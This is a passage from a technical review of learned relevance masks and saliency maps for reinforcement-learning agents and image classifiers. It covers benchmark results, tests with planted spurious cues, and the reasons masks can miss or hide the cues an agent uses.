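The tests used ten games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played 100 unseen ones, with ten random seeds per method. One baseline was the same attention network without masks, and another put a pixel mask like MaDi's in front of that network. The table shows average returns on training levels, then on unseen levels, for seven of the games.

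| Game | Plain attention | With pixel mask | Sparse masked attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 5.33 → 3.85 | 6.81 → 4.86 | 13.24 → 10.95 |
| Bigfish | 14.42 → 11.32 | 15.75 → 11.96 | 26.51 → 21.61 |
| Chaser | 3.19 → 2.71 | 2.26 → 2.25 | 9.33 → 8.73 |
| Maze | 5.78 → 4.88 | 6.34 → 4.49 | 9.77 → 5.41 |
| CoinRun | 9.68 → 8.42 | 9.32 → 8.21 | 9.51 → 8.84 |
| Fruitbot | 31.45 → 30.07 | 31.46 → 29.61 | 32.49 → 30.74 |
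| Leaper | 9.74 → 8.88 | 9.04 → 8.39 | 9.75 → 9.11 |

In Dodgeball, sparse masked attention more than doubled the return on both training and unseen levels, so much of its advantage on unseen levels comes from learning the game better. It also kept 83 per cent of its training return on unseen levels, compared with 72 per cent for plain attention and 71 per cent with the pixel mask.

In Maze, a large advantage in training almost disappeared on unseen levels. Horsch and colleagues argue that an agent needs nearly the whole picture to solve a maze, so there is little to leave out. The gains in CoinRun, Fruitbot and Leaper were small, and in CoinRun an ordinary image-processing network scored slightly higher, at 8.92. CoinRun's unseen levels also have the coin at the far right, so the score can't distinguish an agent that uses the coin from one that just runs to the end.

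### When the mask itself fails on new levels

The pixel mask improved on plain attention in only four of the ten games. Horsch and colleagues attribute this to the mask network, which is itself a neural network trained on the same 200 levels. A policy that receives only the relevant pixels may work on any level, but the mask network may select the wrong pixels on an unseen one. They argue that the mask network has to generalise as well as the policy does.

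The design of masks learned together with the policy restricts what each mask decision can depend on. In the first attention layer, whether a connection opens depends only on the features of the two positions it joins. Later layers can use information from more of the image, but only what earlier masks have let through. A change in a distant background is therefore less likely to alter the mask.

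The contrast may be less sharp for MaDi, because a network of three convolutional layers normally computes each pixel's weight from a small patch around it. Horsch and colleagues also describe adding a pixel mask but don't mention MaDi's augmentation. If they left it out, the comparison omits the part of the method that creates training pressure to hide anything.

Attention maps from Dodgeball, where the player has to avoid walls, enemies and thrown balls, illustrate the argument. On a training level, plain attention focused on the player, the enemies and some structural features of the level. The agent with the pixel mask ignored distant enemies but still used some structural features. On an unseen level, this agent also gave weight to areas with no apparent meaning. The sparse agent focused on the player's surroundings on both levels.

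Structural features can reveal which of the 200 levels the agent is playing, so the agent could have memorised what to do there. A pixel mask would then have left this shortcut in place. But the maps show only one example of each kind, and nearby walls are relevant to the task. A more direct test would be to move a distant wall and check whether the agent acts differently.

### One fixed weight for each variable

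*A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces* (Senapati and Hanna, 2026) uses no mask network, which avoids the problem of one failing on new observations. The agents receive a list of measurements, such as joint angles, instead of an image. Each measurement has a single mask weight that does not depend on the observation. The weight starts at 0.5 and changes only through the ordinary reinforcement learning loss.

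The tests used 12 control tasks with 40 extra variables, half of them random noise and half computed from the agent's own actions. None affected the reward or the variables that mattered. The mask brought agents much closer to the performance of agents that never received the extra variables. Averaged over the tasks, the mask did about as well as MaDi with one learning algorithm and better with another.

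The masks were clearest in tasks where the agents did well. In Reacher, which uses a simple two-jointed arm, all but two of the weights ended near 0 or 1. In a harder swimming task, the weights stayed between those extremes, although relevant variables still tended to rank above irrelevant ones. The mask could learn from either the policy's loss or the critic's loss, but when a single mask learned from both, returns fell almost to zero. Senapati and Hanna conclude that the two losses pull the mask in conflicting directions.

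They also analysed a small prediction problem to find out when training suppresses an irrelevant variable. The correct answer is *y* = *kx* + *c*, where *x* is relevant, and the model also receives *d*, a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with *y*. The model predicts

*w*₀ + *w*₁*u*₁*x* + *w*₂*u*₂*d*,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the mask weights and the *w*'s are ordinary network weights. On average, a training step lowers *u*₂ when

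*w*₂ ( *w*₀/2 + *w*₂*u*₂/3 − *c*/2 )

is positive, and raises it when this is negative.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the model has already learned it, so *w*₀ is also 1. The expression is then *w*₂²*u*₂/3, which is positive whenever the model uses *d*, so the mask weight falls. If *w*₀ is instead still 0, *w*₂ is 1 and *u*₂ is 0.5, the expression is −1/3 and the mask weight rises. Since *d* averages one half, it can partly make up for the missing constant, and training increases its mask weight for as long as that helps.

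The formula also shows that a variable can keep a mask weight after the model stops using it. If *w*₂ reaches 0, the model ignores *d*, the expression becomes 0 and *u*₂ stops changing. The mask could then give *d* a weight of 0.4 even though *d* has no influence on the output.

### Random distractors and predictive cues

A spurious cue helps predict the reward in training, but the extra variables in Senapati and Hanna's tests did not. If the random number *d* in their model were replaced with an exact copy of *x*, the prediction would depend on *x* multiplied by *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂, and training would stop changing the weights once this sum equaled *k* and the constant was right. As in Song and colleagues' linear example, any split between the original and the copy would fit equally well, so the mask could keep either.

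Training with this loss removes random distractors from the mask because they add error, but a cue that predicts as well as the goal-relevant feature adds no error, so it can remain. A penalty on mask size would favor one of the two, but possibly the wrong one. If the timer's digits cover fewer pixels than the pit, the penalty favors keeping the timer instead of the pit.

*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) makes a similar point about prediction models that explain their output by selecting part of the input. A mask trained to preserve as much information as possible about the answer selects whatever predicts it best. Several parts of a sentence may be highly correlated with the answer even when only one plausibly explains it.

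Augmentation doesn't necessarily help either. Blending a frame with a photograph adds noise to both the timer and the pit, and a faint 12 still appears whenever the pit does. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested SVEA, the augmentation method on which MaDi builds, with a cue that predicts the right behaviour. Each task had two versions of the body the agent controls, with different shapes that required different policies. In training, one was blue 95 per cent of the time and the other green 95 per cent of the time.

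When Dunion and colleagues reversed the colours, or made them unrelated to shape, SVEA's return fell in the tasks it had learned. In a further pole-balancing test, SVEA averaged a return of 220 with 216 unseen colours. Adding a loss that separates correlated features inside the network raised this to 692. The 5 per cent of exceptions in training gave the agent some reason to use shape, but evidently not enough. Dunion and colleagues did not test a mask. A mask with a single weight per pixel couldn't have removed the colour without also dimming the shape.

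In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) compared ways of selecting variables before training. In one experiment, a hidden signal influenced the agent's actions and also drove 12 irrelevant variables, so those variables correlated with the actions. A method based on statistical association had an F1 score of 0.919 without the hidden signal and 0.403 with it, where 1 means keeping all the right variables and no others. With the signal, the method kept an average of 8.5 of the 12 irrelevant variables.

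The paper's own method scored about 0.95 with the hidden signal present. It replaces the agent's actions with random ones and keeps the variables whose movement changes. Random actions don't depend on the signal, so the misleading correlation disappears. These selectors don't learn from reward, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about built-in masks. It does show that a method can reject unrelated noise and still accept correlated variables.

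Randomising actions identifies what the agent can control, which isn't the same as what the task requires. The method would correctly drop the timer in the side-scrolling game, because the timer runs at the same speed whatever the agent does. But it would wrongly keep the brake light on a car's dashboard, because the light responds to the car's own braking. It would also drop a traffic light, which the driver can't control but has to obey.

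*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) states the condition for success more directly. It trains a mask together with a robot policy that imitates a human expert. Irrelevant features may correlate with the expert's actions, so the method relies on cases where such a feature changes but the action doesn't. They report that the mask rejected the positions of unrelated objects and the colour of the background. If every demonstration had tied the background to the action, the mask would have had no such cases to learn from.

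These results suggest that training for reward leads a mask to remove random distractors but not cues that predict reward as well as the task-relevant features do. The evidence is partly indirect, because neither Dunion and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained a built-in mask on the misleading cue. If so, a built-in mask offers little protection against shortcuts, but it could still help detect them, because any cue the policy uses has to pass through the mask.

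## Do masks reveal a cue that was planted on purpose?

If a mask puts weight on a scoreboard, either the agent relies on the scoreboard or the mask is wrong, and the mask alone can't show which. Experimenters can remove much of this doubt by planting a cue themselves. They can train some agents with a cue that predicts the right action and others with a useless version of it, then check which agents respond to it. Marking the cue counts as a hit if the agent uses it and a false alarm if the agent ignores it.

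In a test with a planted cue, a correct mask shows what the agent uses, even if the agent ought to use something else. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) adopts this standard for explanations of prediction models. It favours artificial data because removing a feature from a natural image leaves a gap that must be filled, and the filling can itself disturb the model.

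No one appears to have published a test of whether learned relevance masks reveal a cue that was planted on purpose. The closest evidence comes from saliency maps of game-playing agents and from explanations of image classifiers.

### Hint pixels in three Atari games

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, planted a cue in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Their saliency map blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how much the agent's output changes. For a patch centred on pixel (*i*, *j*), the altered frame is

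*I*′ = *I* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + *A* ⊙ *M*.

Here *I* is the current frame, *A* is a blurred copy of it, and *M* is a soft spot that is strongest at (*i*, *j*) and fades with distance. Earlier frames stay sharp. The saliency of the patch is

*S*(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖π*ᵤ*(*I*) − π*ᵤ*(*I*′)‖²,

where π*ᵤ* is the list of scores that the agent gives its possible actions before converting them to probabilities. If blurring changes three scores from 2, 0 and 1 to 1, 1 and 1, the saliency is ½(1 + 1 + 0), or 1. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down. They chose blurring because a grey square would add new edges and colours, while blurring the ball in Pong mainly makes its position less certain.

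The researchers planted a cue by encoding the action an expert agent would choose in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. After three million frames, every agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

In all three games, the saliency maps clearly showed that agents with true hints focused on the hint pixels and control agents did not. The control agents also had hint pixels on screen, so visibility alone can't explain the difference.

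Greydanus and colleagues also surveyed 31 students, who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, first in plain videos and then in videos with saliency maps. The table shows which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| | Can't tell | Agent with true hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain videos | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| With saliency maps | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 67.7 per cent named the hint pixels as the other agent's main source of information, the same share that had named the ball without them.

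Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the change could come from watching the agents a second time. The cue was also conspicuous and stayed in a fixed place at the edge of the screen. The researchers compared maps by eye instead of counting hits and false alarms over many agents.

The result doesn't transfer directly to masks either. In some frames, the agents with true hints attended to both the hint pixels and the ball. In those frames, a mask fitted by action matching could keep the ball and drop the hint, as with the pit and the timer.

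Without a planted cue, the same maps are harder to interpret. As the ball approached an ordinary Pong agent, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent. This is plausible, but they had no control agent.

### Cues that people don't already suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find a spurious cue when they don't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each task they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

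A *spurious score* tested whether each model used its cue. The score is the share of images that move to the cued class when the cue is added, counting only images the model had put in a different class. If 90 of 100 such images move, the score is 0.9. A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then tested four kinds of heat map, using a measure of visual similarity in which 1 means identical:

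- For a known cue, they compared a spurious model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue.
- For an unknown cue, they compared the maps that spurious and normal models produce for clean images. If these look alike, clean images give no warning.
- For false alarms, they compared a normal model's map of an image containing the cue with the same ideal map.

The table gives the range over the four kinds of map.

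| Task | Tag, spurious model (higher is better) | Tag, normal model (lower is better) | Blur, spurious model (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The maps largely missed the blur. They generally marked the tag, whether or not the model used it. For dog breeds, the simplest kind of map resembled the ideal map slightly more for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71), so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model relied on it. A Duckietown mask may have produced a similar false alarm when it marked a yellow line for an agent trained without one.

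The results for clean images are less clear. With the tag as the cue, similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue, but by their own rule of thumb these values mean weak similarity. Comparing pairs of normal models would have shown how much the maps differ even without a planted cue.

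Their study of 200 people is more direct. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, told | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, told |
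|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who hadn't been told about possible cues more hesitant about the spurious model, but their ratings fell only to the midpoint of the scale. Only one group had a median below the midpoint. Its members had been told about possible cues and saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a feature chosen by the user.

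An unknown cue is harder to find because a person has to choose what each method examines, and that choice depends on already suspecting the cue. To find the tag with heat maps, a person has to inspect an image that contains it, explain the class associated with the tag, and notice that the tag matters. Concept scores cover only the concepts someone thought to test. A ranking of influential training images can reveal the tag if the person starts from a tagged image. Adebayo and colleagues also tried dividing images into candidate concepts automatically, but this isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of examples and failed for the stripes and the blur.

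Part of this difficulty can disappear for agents, because a timer or a row of hint pixels is on screen in nearly every frame, so almost any frame will show the cue. That may help explain why the students in the Breakout survey did better, although they also had a control agent for comparison. A cue that appears only occasionally would be as hard to find as the hospital tag.

### Signs that a classifier can read and people can't

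Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity measures were hard to interpret. In a toy example, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, while a perfect explanation scored 1.

They replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models, then trained the classifier to tell them apart using explanations from 70 of each. They tested it on the other 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time. On a set of simple three-dimensional shapes, the classifier used heat maps to identify the type of model correctly at least 98.7 per cent of the time for each of three cues. On a set of flat shapes, it was right 71.7 to 83.1 per cent of the time.

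On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was just as accurate on maps for clean images from unrelated classes, even though Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of the cue in them. So explanations can contain evidence that people miss. But the classifier had learned from labelled models with the same cue, so the experiment doesn't provide a way to discover a cue nobody has thought of.

Later work on image models looks for unknown cues in other ways. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to specific regions of training images, and report that this exposes shortcuts based on small patches that conventional methods miss. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) divides a frozen model's internal activity into candidate concepts and searches for spurious ones without labels for the cue. Suppressing the concepts it found substantially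 improved accuracy on the group of images the model classified least accurately in two standard tests, including the waterbird photographs.

### Tests on agents since 2025

In a newer experiment with agents, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) planted goals instead of cues. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue one of four goals (eat dots, hunt ghosts, survive or lose a life quickly), then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. With saliency maps, people were right 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing and 53.0 per cent with videos of similar moments from the agent's training. For every goal, the most common answer with saliency maps was wrong, so people were drawing the wrong conclusions from what the maps highlighted. People's confidence was a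 poor guide to whether they were right.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a version of Pong with a second ball that earns nothing. The researchers added up the saliency on each object, then gave 20 trained agents 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with more saliency. They also sometimes went for the worthless ball, which had kept some saliency after training. However, the second ball was a distraction, not a cue that predicted reward.

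Other studies plant a predictive cue but don't test whether a map or mask reveals it. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) drew an indicator of the previous action on the screen in 15 Atari games. The average score of ordinary behavioural cloning fell from 734 to 263 in Demon Attack, but only from 22.4 to 22.1 in Freeway. Training on these altered games could therefore produce agents that rely on the cue to different degrees, but the researchers compared only the agents' scores in these games.

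*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real-robot task in which background colour was correlated with the right way to pull a book from a shelf. With a white background, the robot often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book lay on top, and it succeeded in only 44 per cent of attempts. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how much each training demonstration helps or harms the robot's performance. Using these estimates to rebalance the demonstrations raised success to 84 per cent. The method traces a failure to demonstrations, but someone still has to notice what those demonstrations have in common.

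### An experiment for learned masks

A test of learned masks could combine parts of these studies. Experimenters would train perhaps 100 agents with an indicator of their true previous action and 100 with a random indicator, then freeze each agent and change the indicator to see whether the agent's action follows it. *PerturBot* (2026) offers a suitable measure for robots. It pairs edits that should not affect the action with edits that should change it by a known amount, which distinguishes a policy that ignores only the cue from one that ignores all its input.

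The experimenters would next fit masks by action matching and by reward matching, without knowing which agents use the cue. Built-in masks would need separate agents, because a built-in mask changes what the policy learns. The experimenters would record the share of each mask's weight that falls on the indicator, choose a threshold for that share using some of the agents, and count hits and false alarms on the rest.

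The number of correct flags and the number of false ones both matter. Suppose a mask flags 90 per cent of the agents that use a cue and 20 per cent of those that don't. If one agent in ten uses the cue, then among 1,000 agents the mask would flag 90 correctly and 180 wrongly, so two out of three flags would be false.

That design tests only a known cue. To test for unknown cues, researchers would show the masks to people who had heard nothing about the indicator and ask them what each agent relies on. Some of the agents would have no planted cue. The cue would have to vary between the others, or people would learn it after the first few. Some cues should also be harder to detect than a bright mark at the edge of the screen. Examples are a faint pattern, an object that appears in one frame out of fifty, or a change in the brightness of the whole image.

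## Why can a mask miss a cue that the agent uses?

A test with planted cues would show how often masks miss a cue, but not why. Some misses are ordinary errors, such as when the mask network picks the wrong pixels on a new level. Others happen even when the mask scores as well as possible on the measure used to fit it.

### Two cues for the same action

Suppose an agent in a paddle game can tell when to move from either the ball or a timer. In one frame both signal 1, and the agent moves with strength 1. A mask gives the ball a weight *b* and the timer a weight *t*, and these weights scale the two signals. Action matching with the SSINet loss, at the setting α = 0.04 that Shi and colleagues used, then minimises

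½ (1 − *action on the masked frame*)² + 0.04 (*b* + *t*).

If the agent acts when either cue signals, the strength of its action is the larger of *b* and *t*. With the timer hidden, the loss is ½(1 − *b*)² + 0.04*b*, which reaches its minimum of 0.0392 at *b* = 0.96. Hiding the ball instead gives the same minimum. Keeping both at 0.96 raises the loss to 0.0776 without improving the action. The best masks are therefore (0.96, 0) and (0, 0.96), and the first leaves out the timer even though the agent uses it.

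An agent that averages the two signals acts with strength (*b* + *t*)/2, and its loss is lowest whenever *b* + *t* = 1.84. Neither weight can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.84. Every mask that minimizes the loss therefore keeps both cues visible.

An agent that acts on either the ball or the timer uses the timer, because it would still move by the timer if the ball disappeared. In a real image, the ball usually covers fewer pixels than a row of digits, so the size penalty would favour a mask that shows only the ball, and the mask would look reassuring.

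More recordings help only if they include frames where the cues disagree. If the timer signals 1 and the ball signals 0, the mask has to keep the timer to reproduce the agent's action. If the two cues always agree in training, the recordings contain no such frames, so the agent can learn to use the timer and the mask can still leave it out.

Image classifiers can also have this kind of redundancy. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that preserved at least 90 per cent of a classifier's confidence. In their widest search, 18 per cent of the photographs had two to four such sets with no patch in common. They also report an average of 1.87 sets per photograph, which is too high to fit the 18 per cent figure, so the exact frequency is uncertain.

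Shitole and colleagues suggest showing people several sufficient regions together, along with how much the classifier's confidence drops when each patch is removed. In a study, 100 participants predicted which of two partly covered images the classifier would recognise more confidently. Those who saw diagrams of this kind did better than those who saw a single heat map.

Another fix is to check what the mask hides. Zhang, Lee and Wang (2024), in *Comprehensive Attribution*, distinguish *sufficiency*, where the kept part determines the answer, from *completeness*, where the hidden part contains no information about it. They train a separate network on whole images and use it to classify the hidden part. The mask's loss rises when that network classifies it correctly.

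A frozen agent could itself replace this network, much as in VisionMask's test with inverted masks. In the ball-and-timer example, one could add half the square of the agent's action on the inverted image to the loss. The mask (0.96, 0) leaves the timer at full strength in the inverted image, which adds 0.5 to the loss. The best mask is then (0.96, 0.96), which shows both cues and has a total loss of 0.0784. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the backgrounds of their images contained no spurious features, so their results don't show whether a complete mask would expose one.

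### Masks that carry a message

When a mask and the network that reads the masked input learn together, the shape of the mask can carry information. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed this with L2X, a method in which a *selector* chooses parts of the input and a *predictor* classifies from those parts alone. When the selector could pass on only one pixel from each 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the predictor still named the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time.

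The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had classified the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues also proved that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best selector under a size penalty keeps at most one feature. A penalty on mask size therefore encourages this kind of encoding.

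In the side-scrolling game, a built-in mask could reveal a certain patch of sky to the policy depending on the timer. The policy would learn to jump whenever that patch appeared. The mask would give the timer a weight of 0 in every frame, even though the timer determined every jump.

A mask can also hide a feature that decides which rule applies. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, call this a *switch feature* and give the example of a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. The selector can replace the temperature with 0 on every warm day. The predictor learns that 0 means warm, so it loses no accuracy, and the mask omits the temperature on those days.

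Ellinson and colleagues proved that a jointly trained system can leave a switch out of its mask at least as often as the switch is in its most common setting. In their tests, the switch had two equally common settings. L2X marked the switch in about 58 per cent of cases, and a similar method, INVASE, marked it in about 51 per cent. A traffic light is a switch for a driver, so a built-in mask could omit the light in every frame where it is green.

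To prevent such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained the predictor separately, on inputs with each feature hidden at random half the time. Their method, REAL-X, then trains the selector against this predictor, which cannot learn the selector's code. They also trained an independent evaluation model, EVAL-X, on randomly masked inputs and used it to classify the digits from each method's selections.

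| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy with EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The comparison may favour REAL-X, since its predictor and the judge were trained in the same way. But two radiologists also preferred REAL-X when they ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, giving it an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next best. In tests with artificial data, REAL-X also marked the switch feature every time.

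Ellinson and colleagues kept joint training but replaced each hidden value with a random value of the same feature from the data instead of 0, so a hidden temperature looks like any other temperature. The method typically found the switch in every case, and its average stayed above 99.4 per cent even when the features were strongly correlated. But on credit-card records with highly correlated features, 28 to 39 per cent of the features it marked in the switch tasks were wrong.

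An explanation can get a good score from a judge and still contain a code. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) proved that EVAL-X and two other scores don't reliably rank explanations without codes above those with them. They proposed a score that does, and used it to find codes in explanations language models had written for the sentiment of film reviews.

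Training the selector and predictor jointly can even create a cue that the data never contained. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a selector that marked a full stop as the reason for a positive judgement of a beer's appearance. If the selector happens to include full stops more often for positive reviews, the predictor can learn to treat them as a positive sign. Training then makes the selector include them for positive reviews even more often.

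Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor on random fragments containing 10 per cent of each review. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent when given such fragments. The first predictor's accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, so it had at least partly memorised the fragments. To counter this, they train an attacker to select words that push the predictor towards a wrong answer, then train the predictor to favour no answer when given those words.

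None of these experiments involved game-playing agents. But a built-in mask and its policy also learn together, which could give the policy a shortcut that the game does not contain.

### Predictive regions and late masks

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* that a selector trained only on task success can favour regions that are predictive but spurious. A mask that keeps such a region at least makes it visible. They also describe a fault that hides the cue. Many image models apply the mask only after several layers have mixed information from across the image. The mask may then keep only a bird, while the features at the bird's position already contain information about the water behind it.

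Two classifiers of bird species show the size of this effect. Both took their masks from a model trained on human-drawn outlines. When the mask was applied to the input, accuracy fell from 91.4 per cent on ordinary photographs to 88.8 per cent on misleading backgrounds. When it was applied late, accuracy fell from 90.7 to 74.8 per cent. Both masks would show a bird, but the second classifier was still responding to the background.

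Aniraj and colleagues propose iFAM, a method with two stages. The first stage processes the whole image and divides it into a few object parts and a background, using additional losses that favour distinct parts recurring across images. It gives each patch a weight of exactly 0 or 1. The second stage is a separate network that receives only the patches with weight 1 and classifies the image. Both stages are trained together from class labels, without annotated outlines.

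The table compares iFAM with reduced versions of it. The last column gives the accuracy on the hardest group in a test with cats and dogs, where most training pictures show cats indoors and dogs outdoors.

| Version | Birds, ordinary backgrounds (%) | Birds, misleading backgrounds (%) | Cats and dogs, hardest group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, four parts | 90.1 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| Weights between 0 and 1 | 90.6 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
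| One part, no part losses | 90.3 | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| No second stage | 89.1 | 76.0 | 75.5 |

The version with one part and no part losses is an ordinary selector and predictor. It performs as well as the full method on ordinary backgrounds but worse when the backgrounds change. That supports the argument about task success, although this version also has fewer parts, so the missing losses may not explain the whole difference.

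The remedy is incomplete. When Aniraj and colleagues used eight parts for the cats and dogs, one part captured furnishings and other indoor elements. Removing it raised accuracy on the hardest group from 78.8 to 81.7 per cent. The mask showed the spurious cue, but someone had to recognise it or use labelled validation images to find the harmful part.

Selecting masks by how well they predict the class can still find the right object. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) selected the mask that gave the correct class the highest probability. In a sample of 100 waterbird and landbird images, this picked something other than the bird only five times. Classification accuracy was 96.0 per cent with the selected masks and 96.7 per cent with the true outlines.

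A method that keeps spurious regions out of the mask can produce a better classifier, but it could mislead someone auditing an existing agent. Suppose a frozen agent relies on a scoreboard, but the loss for its mask favours objects such as characters and monsters. That loss might then cause the mask to leave out the scoreboard.

### Black objects and unnatural images

A frozen agent can't learn a code from its mask, but it has usually never seen an image with parts blacked out. Jethani and colleagues point out that such inputs lie outside the model's training data, so its response to them is unpredictable. A mask might keep irrelevant scenery because the agent behaves oddly without it. It might also drop a real cue because an unusual pattern of visible patches happens to produce the right action.

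A mask can miss a black object because multiplying black by any weight gives black. Suppose the ball is black, the court is white, and an agent moves if a certain spot on the court is black. When the ball is at that spot, the weight there has no effect, so the size penalty lowers it to 0. When the ball is elsewhere, a weight of 0 would turn the white spot black, and the agent would move as if the ball were there. To prevent this, the mask gives the spot a weight of 0.96, with the same loss as before. The mask therefore marks the spot when it is empty but not when the ball is there.

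Shi and colleagues used a slight brightening in Tennis, which lets the mask change a black object, but only a little. An object with a brightness of 0.1 can lose only 0.1, while a white object can lose 1. A timer with black digits could therefore still be harder to detect than one with white digits.

*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) fills the hidden area with pixels from a random image instead of black, so the visible part must support the right answer despite a competing picture. For an agent, the filling could come from another frame of the same game, so a hidden timer that read 12 might then read 37. If that change stopped the agent from jumping, the mask would have to leave the timer visible.

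Ellinson and colleagues show that a mask with weights of exactly 0 or 1 can't carry a code if the replacement values are drawn to fit the visible ones. But such replacements can also hide a cue that the agent uses. Beside the pit, the only timer reading that fits the training data is 12, so replacing the timer's value would leave it unchanged. A mask fitted this way could therefore drop the timer even if the timer controlled every jump.

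Drawing from all timer readings, as their practical method would, can expose the agent's reliance. But it also produces frames that never occur in training, such as the pit with the timer at 37, and the agent may respond to the unfamiliar combination. Any replacement that separates two features that always occur together in training will produce such frames.

### Cues with no place on the screen

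An agent that always moves right takes the same action under every mask. The first part of the SSINet loss is then always zero, and the size penalty makes a blank mask the best one.

A mask can also miss a cue that the agent holds in memory. Suppose an agent counts its steps and jumps on the thirtieth. It needs neither the pit nor the timer in the current frame, so a mask for that frame could be blank. An image mask does not cover the step count, because the agent carries it from frame to frame in its internal state.

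A mask can also be blank because the output depends on an object being absent. The grid-world reward model gave an output of 1 when the picture contained no goal block. Blacking out the rest of the picture doesn't add a block, so the output could stay at 1 with everything hidden. A blank mask is still useful to an auditor because it indicates that the agent didn't need the details of the frame, but it can't show whether the agent relied on habit, memory, or the absence of an object.

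Brightness extends the averaging example to many regions. Suppose an agent's action equals the average brightness of *n* equally bright regions. Keeping one region adds at most 1/*n* to the action and 0.04 to the penalty. This is worthwhile with two regions, but with 25 or more the best mask is blank. If the penalty used the average weight instead of the sum, the best masks would have an average weight of 0.96 and keep almost the whole image. Neither a blank mask nor a nearly full one would identify brightness as the cue.

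A mask also cannot remove the camera's viewpoint from an image and leave everything the robot needs for its task. Hiding a bowl, for example, removes evidence about the viewpoint along with the bowl itself.

### Which failures are inherent

A different mask method could fix several of these failures. Checking the part of the input that the mask hides can reveal redundant cues, and training the predictor separately can prevent the mask from encoding the answer. Masking the input instead of later features stops background information from leaking through. The mask can also assign separate weights to earlier frames, speed readings and the agent's memory, in addition to the current image.

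These repairs are likely to raise more false alarms in a search for spurious cues, because a complete mask marks everything that could trigger the action, including harmless features that a small mask might leave out.

A mask can also miss a cue because it only gives a weight to each place in the observation. It can't represent a constant habit or the absence of an object, and it can't separate colour from shape, as with the yellow gem. An explanation in terms of properties or rules might capture these, but it would not be a mask over parts of the observation.

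If two cues are perfectly correlated, as when the timer reads 12 at every pit, the data can't be used to distinguish an agent that needs both cues from one that needs only the pit. Any method for distinguishing these agents has to show the agent a pit without a 12, or a 12 without a pit.

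## How do an agent's own masks compare with human annotations?

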